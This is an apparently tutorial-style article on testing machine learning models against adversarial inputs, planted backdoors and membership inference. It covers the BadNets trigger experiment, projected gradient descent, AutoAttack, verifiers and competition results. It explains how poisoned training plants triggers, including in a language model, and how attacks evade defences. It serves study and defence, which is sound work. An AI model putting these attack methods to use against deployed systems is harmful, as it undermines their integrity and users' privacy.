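# Testing machine learning models for adversarial inputs, backdoors and membership inference

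## The three threats and the parts of a test

A machine learning model is a program that a training algorithm fits to examples. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the training records, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. Developers usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on new examples, but accuracy is a poor guide when somebody wants to make the model fail or use it to learn something its owner meant to keep private.

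Three threats of this kind have their own testing methods. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, within stated limits, so that the model errs on it. A backdoor is a behaviour planted by an attacker who can influence training, and it appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Membership inference is an attempt by someone with access to the finished model to work out whether a given record was in its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes adversarial inputs (under the name "evasion") and backdoors as violations of a system's integrity, and membership inference as a compromise of privacy.

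### A digit classifier in two copies

One small example can illustrate all three threats. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, and a classifier for it has ten possible answers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a small convolutional network (one that scans an image with learned filters) on these digits. This clean copy reached 99.5% accuracy. To make a backdoored copy, they added doctored images to the training set and retrained the same network. Each doctored image had a false label and a bright pixel or small bright pattern in the bottom right corner. In one version the false label was the next digit up, so a marked 3 was labelled 4.

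On ordinary images, the clean copy had an error rate of 0.50% and the backdoored copy 0.48%, so choosing between them by accuracy on those images would have slightly favored the backdoored copy. On patched images, the backdoored copy gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time.

The experiment is old and its network is tiny by present standards, but the method has carried over to much larger models. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library with attacks for all three threats and run a text version of the same backdoor on a language model with three billion parameters.

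### Definitions

Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x, and y for the right answer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial input x′, made from a natural input x, by two conditions:

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

Here D measures distance and ε is the limit on the change. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.3, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can take any value from 0.2 to 0.8. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer t needs f(x′) = t instead, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls a targeted adversarial example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested an undefended digit network with 99.2% accuracy. Altering the test images in a single step, within the 0.3 limit,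 cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

The definition assumes that small changes don't alter the right answer, which fails if the limit is set too high. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, in which nobody could recognise a digit. In some fields, the limit shouldn't be a distance at all. A malware author can change a file as much as they like, as long as it still does its damage.

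A backdoor involves a comparison between two models. Let P(x) = 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Let f\* be the model that honest training would have produced, and g the model that the attacker delivers. In the definition of Gu and colleagues the attacker has two goals:

accuracy of g on the user's own validation images ≥ a

g(x) = l(x) ≠ f\*(x) whenever P(x) = 1

where a is the accuracy at which the user accepts the model and l(x) is the answer the attacker has chosen. For the digit classifier, P picks out images with a bright corner and l turns a 3 into a 4. In a less toy-like case from the same paper, the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and the backdoored network took about 90% of the stop signs that carried it for speed-limit signs. The awkward part for a tester is that P, l and f\* are all unknown. A user who downloads a model has g and perhaps some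 clean images.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a guessing game. A challenger draws a training set and trains a model on it. The challenger then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, may query the model and draw further data from the source, and must guess whether the record came from the training set.

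The simplest decision rule comes from Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. It uses the loss, a number that rises as the model gives the right label y less probability:

guess "member" if −log p(y | x) < τ

Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests that a record was one of them. Suppose a rule classifies a record as a member if its loss is below a threshold τ of 0.05. If the classifier gives a handwritten 7 a probability of 0.99 of being a 7, the loss is about 0.01 and the rule classifies the image as a member. At a probability of 0.90, the loss is about 0.11 and the rule classifies it as a non-member. Either guess may be wrong, since a neatly written 7 is easy to classify whether or not the model trained on it. Yeom and colleagues score such a rule by its advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive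 rate. A rule that flags 70% of members and 50% of non-members has an advantage of 0.2, while random guessing has an expected advantage of 0.

Membership inference matters when being in the training data itself reveals something private about a person, as with a medical study of patients with a rare disease. It is rarely a concern for a dataset of handwritten digits like MNIST.

### Test cases, oracles and adequacy

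Most of the vocabulary of software testing also applies to machine learning models. A test suite is the set of test cases that a tester runs on a model. An oracle is the rule for deciding whether the model passed a test case. An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when the suite is thorough enough that testing can stop.

The oracle is the expensive part of a test. Testers can check a payroll program against its specification, but nobody can specify what makes an image a 7, which is why people train models to recognise one. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, found that companies usually buy the correct answers from data-labelling firms. A cheaper option is a partial oracle, which *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) describes as an automatic check that works for some inputs.

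Adversarial testing has a partial oracle, because the correct label for an image x is also correct for every permitted alteration x′. Zhang and colleagues define local robustness without even that label, requiring only that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within the limit. A model that misreads a 7 as a 1 therefore passes if it makes the same mistake under every permitted alteration.

For backdoors and membership inference, the oracle depends on how the model was trained. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) reduces the requirement for an oracle to determining whether a given test should have passed or failed on a given version of the software. An ordinary digit image does not distinguish a backdoored classifier from a clean copy, because both should read it correctly and nearly always do. Only the trainer knows whether someone poisoned the training, so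 researchers plant the backdoors themselves. For membership inference, the oracle is the list of training records, which a developer has and an outsider usually lacks.

Adequacy is harder still to judge. The familiar criterion for ordinary software is coverage, the share of a fixed list of conditions, such as lines of code or branches, that the suite has met at least once. Zhang and colleagues compared software testing with machine learning testing and listed the adequacy criteria for machine learning as "unknown". Researchers have since worked on substitutes that count conditions on a network's internal values, but no finite suite covers every adversarial input. Even a very large suite can miss a backdoor. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so a suite of any number of such images never contains their trigger.

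### Threat models and access

A threat model defines what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the digit classifier, the attacker might want any wrong digit, know the weights, and be able to change each pixel by up to 0.3. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. It is trivially false if the attacker has no limits, because they can paint a different digit.

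Attackers also vary widely in how much control they have over training. In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues rank this control from reading the training data, through inserting or modifying records, up to corrupting the learning algorithm. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, because the attacker must first plant the trigger and later present it.

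The tester's own access matters as much as the attacker's. A tester with query access sees only inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees the weights and internal values. The loss rule above needs the probability of the right label, but some services that allow queries return only the predicted label. Some tests also need data from the same source as the training set, or control of the training itself, and neither "query access" nor "white-box access" covers these.

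### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

People call a method "model-agnostic" either when it needs only query access to the model or when it works on different architectures without redesign, whatever access it needs. It is clearer to use the term only for the second meaning and state the access separately, because a method can have either property without the other.

The gradient attack of Mądry and colleagues works across architectures but needs white-box access. It repeats one step:

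x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L measures how the loss changes with each pixel. The step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π then brings the image back within the permitted limit. The formula has no terms for layers or filters, and the same attack ran on a small digit network and a much larger network for colour photographs. But computing the gradient directly requires access to the model's weights.

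Some methods of stealing a model need no inside access but depend on the model's architecture. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that work out a network's weights algebraically from its answers to queries. The algebra depends on the operations the network performs, so a different architecture would need different algebra. The loss rule for membership requires neither inside access nor a particular architecture, at least among classifiers that report probabilities.

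A tester may be unable to use even a method that suits every architecture. Vassilev and colleagues describe BagFlip, a defence against poisoned data, as model-agnostic. But it trains on random subsamples of the data and adds noise to both training and test inputs, so an auditor who receives a finished model cannot use it.

### What each test examines

The three tests differ in something more basic than access: the unit that passes or fails.

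An adversarial test keeps the model fixed and treats each input as one trial, so ten thousand images give ten thousand trials. In each trial, a search either finds an alteration that fools the model or fails to find one. The model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network to resist attack. Its accuracy was 95.6% against a single-step attack and 89.3% against a 100-step search from 20 starting points, and a better search could lower that figure further.

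The unit in a backdoor test is a whole model whose trigger is unknown. A scanner returns one verdict on the digit classifier, and using another thousand images does not produce a second trial. To evaluate the scanner, a researcher has to train many models, some clean and some backdoored, and measure its true and false positive rates across them. With fewer than 100 clean models, the smallest non-zero false positive rate the researcher can observe is above 1%. Waheed and colleagues use the attack success rate for backdoors, which requires the researcher to know the trigger and stamp it on test images. That rate measures how well the attack works, but not whether anyone could have found it.

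The unit of a membership test is the link between a record and a training run. The same image of a 7 might stand out after one training run and not after another. In their 2021 paper, Carlini and colleagues treat the test as a choice between two populations of models: those the training algorithm produces from data with the record and those it produces from data without it. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) accordingly assigns a score to every pair of record and model.

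Running the full membership inference game requires training a new model for every trial, which *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes as often impractical. A common shortcut is to train one model on half of a dataset and use the other half as non-members, as Carlini and colleagues did with 50,000 small photographs. This gives many trials, but they all come from one training run.

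| Threat | Unit | Oracle | Access needed | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | An input to a fixed model | The right answer for the unaltered input | Queries can suffice; direct gradient searches need white-box access | Robust accuracy |
| Backdoor | A model whose trigger is unknown | Whether someone planted a backdoor in training | Often white-box access, plus some clean inputs | True and false positive rate over many models; attack success rate if the trigger is known |
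| Membership inference | A record paired with a training run | The list of training records | Queries; for stronger tests, also data for training reference models | True positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1% |

A reference model, in the last row, is a model the tester trains with or without a given record to learn how membership changes behaviour. The low false positive rate matters because an attack that does only slightly better than chance on everyone can't reliably identify any particular person's record as training data.

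The units differ even in Waheed and colleagues' library, which aims for uniformity. Its poisoning attacks take a dataset as input, and all its other attacks take a model.

It also limits how far one test can replace another. The trigger in the digit example takes a pixel from dark to bright, a change well beyond 0.3, so an adversarial search under that limit never tries it. If the tester instead allows any change to a single pixel, the one-pixel trigger counts as an adversarial alteration, and a search on the backdoored copy could find it by chance. But the search would report misclassified images one at a time, and the tester would still have to notice that changing the same corner pixel works on nearly all of them.

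## Why no test suite covers every adversarial input

At a 1969 conference on software engineering, Edsger Dijkstra remarked that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot apply this remark to attacks on models, explaining that finding n failing inputs gives only a lower bound on how many exist, while security requires an upper bound. Passing tests on random inputs supports a statistical bound only for random inputs, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

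The claim that no test suite covers every adversarial input rests on five premises. There are too many permitted variants to try them all. Passing a test on one input is little evidence about nearby inputs. The oracle, which decides whether an output is correct, works only within limits that someone chose. Failures can be too rare for random sampling to find. Attackers can make changes that the tester never listed. There is a reasonable objection to each premise, and some of these objections succeed for small networks.

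### The number of variants

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose brightness comes in 256 levels and the attacker may move each pixel by up to eight levels either way. Each pixel can then take up to 17 values, so one image has up to 17^784 variants, or about 10^965. Black pixels can only get brighter, which lowers the count, but even an entirely black image has about 10^748 variants. A computer that tested a trillion variants per second would need about 10^945 years to test 10^965 of them.

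The large number of variants is an obstacle only when the tester cannot use the result on one variant to work out the results on others. One test is enough for a linear classifier with two classes, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class by the sign of the total. The tester can move every pixel by the full eight levels in whichever direction pushes the total toward the wrong class. If the classifier gets that variant right, it gets all 10^965 right. For a limit on straight-line distance, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows that no change shorter than |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ can alter the answer, where x is the input, w holds the weights and b is a constant.

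### Inputs that behave alike

Testers of ordinary software make that kind of inference all the time. If a payroll program branches at a salary of 50,000, a tester can try one salary on each side and assume the program handles the others the same way. *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) gives conditions under which such reasoning is certain to be correct. A rule for choosing tests is reliable if the suites that satisfy it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one of those suites exposes it. When a rule has both properties, a single passing suite proves the program correct.

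The rule "any thousand permitted variants of this 7" is valid, because if a failing variant exists, some set of a thousand contains it. It is not reliable, because other sets leave that variant out. Running all 10^965 variants would satisfy both conditions, but no tester can run that many. To find a smaller set that satisfies both, the tester has to know which inputs the program treats alike. For ordinary software, testers learn this from the specification and the source code.

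Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, describe a trained network as practically a black box that nobody can analyse to the same degree as source code. In their example, a publicly distributed image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a white shark, but labels it "washbasin" when they flip the photograph left to right.

Many neural networks do have branches. They consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute max(0, z), so a positive z passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes 0. Each unit is therefore a branch with two sides, on and off. Once we fix which units are on, the rest of the network is a linear formula. Inputs with the same on/off pattern form a class, and linear programming, a standard method, can check the whole class at once. But a network with 300 ReLUs, tiny by present standards, has up to 2^300 patterns,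 or about 2 × 10^90, so the classes can far outnumber the tests anyone could run.

### The right answer within the limit

Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) deals with software that has no usable oracle, meaning a way to check whether an output is correct. Either no oracle exists or working out the right output takes too much effort. Some of these programs were written because people did not know the answer. Image classifiers present a similar problem. Adversarial testing uses the original image's label as a partial oracle for the altered image, which works only if the limit on alterations is small enough that the true label cannot change.

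Goodfellow and Papernot concede that the usual distance limits are somewhat arbitrary. Researchers choose small distances because people agree that every input within them has the same label, but the full region where the label stays the same is presumably larger and less regular. A limit can therefore be so low that it excludes large changes that would not mislead a person, or so high that it admits images whose label has changed, like the uniform grey square that Mądry and colleagues describe.

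Text is harder because adding the word "not" changes only four characters, counting the space, and can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that try to prove or refute properties of networks. For one of its benchmarks, safeNLP, researchers started from sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. They generated variants meant to keep the meaning, by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase whole sentences, and turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around all the variants of a sentence and required a small classifier to give the same answer everywhere in the box. The box may also contain sentences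 with a different meaning, depending on the variants and the conversion to numbers, and checking the classifier tests neither of these.

For images, testing doesn't seem to require knowing the full region where the label stays constant. Within a small limit on changes to the image, the oracle seems about as good as any in software testing, and a failure there seems to be a real failure. However, a pass is not evidence about anything outside the limit.

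### Rare failures

A linear classifier also shows why random sampling does so badly. Suppose that all 784 weights have the same size, and that moving one pixel by the full permitted amount shifts the total by one unit. Moving every pixel in the harmful direction then shifts the total by 784 units. If the tester instead moves each pixel up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is √784 = 28 units. A directed change can therefore easily push an image across a boundary 200 units away, but fewer than one in a trillion random changes would do so, and a tester who tried a million of them would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

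On safeNLP in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, a tool that starts from evenly spread sample points, found violations in 203 of 1,080 cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses the same kind of gradient search as Mądry and colleagues, found violations in all 662 cases that had them. The two leading tools proved the other 418 cases safe. The limit of 20 seconds per case may explain part of the gap between SobolBox and SuperSimple.

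This is an argument against random sampling, but competent testers already use directed search, which can also miss failures. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs, the directed search tool SuperSimple found all 33 of the violations that any tool found, and on networks for aircraft collision avoidance it found 38 of 47. But on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples where gradient search tends to miss them, it found none, while the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45. Because those cases are artificial, they don't show how often directed search misses failures in models that people use.

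### Changes nobody listed

Ahuja and colleagues trained a digit classifier to 99.3% accuracy and then rotated the test images. Accuracy fell to 96.2% with the rotation setting at 30 degrees and to 57.0% at 90 degrees. Rotation changes many pixels by large amounts, so a search that caps the change per pixel at a few levels excludes it. The digits were still readable, since a classifier that had also trained on rotated images scored 98.5% at the 90-degree setting.

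No security claim covers every conceivable attacker, but the list of changes that testers cover is growing. One benchmark in the 2026 competition requires proofs against camera movements, although the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Each new type of change needs its own mathematical description before anyone can search it or prove anything about it, while an attacker needs only one type that is missing from the list.

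### What a proof decides

Verification covers a whole set of inputs at once instead of testing them one by one. A complete verifier takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a description of a bad output, and returns either a permitted input that produces a bad output or a proof that none does. In practice, it may run out of time first. An incomplete verifier is usually faster but may fail to certify a safe network.

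*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early complete verifier for ReLU networks. The verifier treats the network as a set of linear equations plus an on/off condition for each unit. It starts from values that may violate some of these conditions and adjusts the values step by step to fix the violations. If this does not settle a unit, the verifier splits the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off.

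"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" (2017) tested its solver on 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. At one test point, proving that no change of up to 0.01 in each input could alter the network's advice took 6 seconds. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours. At another point, the solver found an adversarial change within 0.05 and proved that none existed within 0.025. These running times are now out of date. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, with about two minutes allowed for each.

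### Why proof is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also argued that the verifier's question is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

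The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies every clause. Let each letter be an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and write "not C" as 1 − C. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU is enough to compute

yᵢ = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

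which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The output of the network is the sum of the yᵢ. With n clauses, it reaches n exactly when every clause holds. Anyone who could quickly decide whether some input makes the output n could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

The original argument had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired. An input can take any value between 0 and 1, and the extra units that were supposed to force it to one end did not do so. Sälzer and Lange used

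z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The other gap concerned the solution to be checked. Katz and colleagues had used the failing input itself, but writing it down might take an unmanageable number of digits. The on/off pattern of the ReLUs works better, because once the pattern is known only a linear program remains. The repaired proof also shows how little it takes to make the problem hard. It is still at least as hard as anything in NP for networks with one layer and one output. Keeping the number of ReLUs below a fixed bound is enough to make it easy, in this technical sense.

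NP-completeness is a statement about worst cases. Unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly (the open question of whether P = NP), every complete verifier will be slow on some networks. It may still be fast on the networks people train, and even on some networks built from 3-SAT puzzles. The 2026 competition included 100 networks of this second kind, from puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

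### Certifying with queries alone

Unlike complete verifiers, which need white-box access, randomized smoothing needs only queries to the model, and it works for any architecture and model size. It replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise to each of many copies, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every change shorter than

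R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. This works because a small shift of the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. Even in the worst case, where f has a flat boundary at right angles to the change, the majority cannot switch until the shift reaches R.

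In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. These figures don't indicate the current best results, but the method has inherent limits.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so an auditor who queries the original model f gets no guarantee about f. To use the certificate, the owner has to deploy g and run many queries for each answer. More noise also reduces accuracy. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the smoothed classifier with the least noise was right 67% of the time and the one with the most noise 44%. Because g's probabilities are estimated from samples, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester sets in advance.

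The shape of the certified region also limits which changes the certificate covers. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 produces a total change of length 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, far outside a radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian noise cannot certify anything beyond the ball of radius R unless the tester knows more about f than these probabilities. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) covers later work that certifies other shapes and several negative results about smoothing.

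### How far verification had reached by 2026

The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

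| Networks | Parameters | Questions the winner settled |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The last row is impressive but easy to misread. Some of the VGG16 questions allow the attacker to change a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Architecture matters as well as size. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG16, and the winner still left 77 questions open, at a limit of 1/255 per pixel. (Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as safe. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known adversarial examples, so it may not expose a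 tool that wrongly reports safety.)

There has been progress since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues put the limit of complete methods at networks with about 100,000 activations. But the three-billion-parameter language model in Waheed and colleagues' library is more than 20 times the size of VGG16 and about 40,000 times the size of the transformers.

Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this lowers its accuracy. One of the competition's networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 83.5% of test images correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% and reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%.

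Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, returned at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of producing proofs that others can check.

Where a proof is feasible, it covers every permitted variant, so failures can't be missed because the variants are too numerous to test or the failures too rare to find. It doesn't show whether the limit or the list of permitted changes was well chosen, and a proof about one photograph covers only images close to it. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that nobody can list in advance all the natural inputs a model will meet. Some control networks avoid this problem because they have so few inputs, between two and six, that a verifier can check their entire operating range. The competition's winner settled all 12 questions of that kind.

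### Coverage as a stopping rule

Researchers who design coverage criteria can reply that they never promised to cover every input. Ahuja and colleagues say that exhaustive testing is not achievable for these models, and present coverage as a way to decide when to stop testing. Software engineers likewise measure line coverage even though a suite that runs every line of a program may still miss a bug.

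The reply is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses coverage merely for being incomplete, but it doesn't show that meeting a particular criterion is a good point at which to stop testing. With line coverage, there is at least a clear reason to continue until every line has run, because a test cannot expose a fault in a line it never runs. That reason is weaker for a neural network, where nearly every input passes through nearly every unit. Suppose a criterion requires only that each of 300 ReLUs be on at least once and off at least once. Two inputs could in principle satisfy it, even though there are up to 2^300 on-off patterns. Rare failures also matter more when there is an attacker, who can reuse any they find. A coverage score is useful against attackers only if suites with higher scores find more of the failures that attackers can exploit, and establishing that takes experiments.

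## Searching for adversarial inputs

Instead of choosing inputs to raise a coverage score, a tester can search directly for inputs that make the model fail. For an image classifier, the usual procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the change that the attacker may make.
2. Measure accuracy on unaltered images.
3. Run an attack that follows the model's gradient.
4. Run attacks that need only the model's scores, or only its labels.
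5. Design an attack against this particular model and its defences.
6. Count an image as a failure if any attack succeeded on it, and report the share that survived them all.

The reported share is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so a careless search makes the model look more robust than it is. This is a problem when the person running the search also designed the defence.

### The limit and the clean baseline

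By convention, researchers let each pixel change by up to 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

Measuring accuracy under attack starts with accuracy on unaltered images. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard and library of robust image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives a worked example with 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classifies 46 of the unaltered images correctly, or 92%. A first gradient attack fools it on 19 of those 46, leaving 27, or 54%. A second attack, run only on those 27, fools it on one more, leaving 26, or 52%. A simpler gradient attack, run earlier on the same 50 images, left accuracy at 58%.

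Fifty images are enough for a demonstration but too few for a reliable measurement, because the standard error is about seven percentage points, more than the gap between the weakest and strongest attack in the example. On the full test set of 10,000 images, the same network scores 59.53% against a stronger set of attacks.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated step that Mądry and colleagues used on their digit networks:

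x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′)) )

Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss L, and Π keeps the result within ε of the original image.

Take an image with just two pixels, both at brightness 0.50, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04. Suppose the model gives the right answer as long as the following score is positive:

s = 0.1 + u + 0.2v + 10uv

Here u and v are the changes to the first and second pixels. The loss rises as s falls, so the goal of the attack is to lower s.

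| Step | First pixel | Second pixel | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.40 (pulled back from 0.38) | 0.54 | −0.032 |

At the start, darkening either pixel lowers s, so the first step darkens both. Once the first pixel is darker, the term 10uv reverses the effect of the second pixel, so darkening it further would raise s. The attack recomputes the gradient, brightens the second pixel instead, and causes a misclassification at the third step. An attack that used the whole 0.10 in a single step would have darkened both pixels to 0.40, where s is 0.08 and the model is still correct.

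Real images have hundreds or thousands of pixels, and the search can get stuck. So testers often run PGD several times from random starting points within the limit.

### When the gradient misleads

PGD can fail badly even on a model that is easy to fool. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of these failures to PGD's fixed step size and its usual cross-entropy loss.

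The usual loss, −log p(y | x), depends on the probability of the right label. If a model scores three classes at 10, 7 and 4, and the first is right, converting the scores to probabilities gives the right class about 0.95. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking, so the model gives the same answers, but the computer rounds the probability to 1 and the gradient to 0, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in.

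Croce and Hein replaced this loss with one that ignores the scale of the scores:

L = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the incorrect classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, L is −3/6, or −0.5, both before and after the multiplication.

The choice of loss function can greatly change how robust a network appears. One CIFAR-10 network classified 93.52% of unaltered images correctly, and 89.48% after a gradient attack with the usual loss. Its accuracy fell to 0.00% under a targeted attack with a new loss. The network's designers had reported 31.4% accuracy under attack.

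Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking, which *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes as hiding gradients without addressing the underlying vulnerability. A defence that rounds pixel values or adds noise can mask the gradient even if its designer didn't intend it to.

### AutoAttack

Carlini and colleagues had published guidelines in 2019 for avoiding such mistakes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises them as advice to use adaptive attacks, try a diverse set of attacks and check that each has converged. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could overestimate robustness. They wanted a test that needed no tuning, so they combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack.

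| Attack | How it searches | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with the usual loss and an automatic step size | Gradients |
| APGD-T | The same search with the new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | Gradients |
| FAB-T | Looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong class | Gradients |
| Square Attack | Random search over permitted changes, with up to 5,000 queries | Scores |

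The automatic step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues from the best image found so far.

The ensemble includes Square Attack because a misleading gradient can make the other three attacks all fail. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it. It was the strongest of the four, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. On the robust digit network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 90.57% under the best gradient attack and 88.56% under Square Attack. Under all four attacks together it was 88.50%, slightly below what Mądry and colleagues had measured.

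An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks fools the model, which can lower the measured accuracy even when one attack is clearly the strongest. On one CIFAR-10 network, the best single attack left 29.10% of images correctly classified, while the four together left 26.93%, because other attacks succeeded on some images where the best one failed.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight of those. They also tested nine cases of defences that add randomness, averaging 20 gradient computations at each step because every call to the model gives a slightly different gradient. All nine scored below their published figures. These networks are now several years old, but AutoAttack is still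 a standard test.

For most networks, nobody knows how close AutoAttack's estimate is to the true robust accuracy, but for a few, proofs supply a lower bound. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. The attack therefore missed failures on at most 0.4% of the test images. This is encouraging, but the gap may be larger for other networks, because training a network to be easy to verify may also make it easier to attack.

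### Testing with queries alone

Square Attack needs the model's scores. A tester who sees only labels can start from an image the model already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original, keeping only the moves that leave the answer wrong. This takes many queries because each label reveals little.

Testers can also craft inputs on a different model and try them on the target. For example, RobustBench includes a defence that adds an extra block to an existing network. AutoAttack alone left the defended network with 71.28% accuracy. Adding images crafted on the network without the block lowered this to 64.20%.

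### Signs of a weak search

A tester judging someone else's result can often spot a weak search without running a better one. Several checks follow from logic alone.

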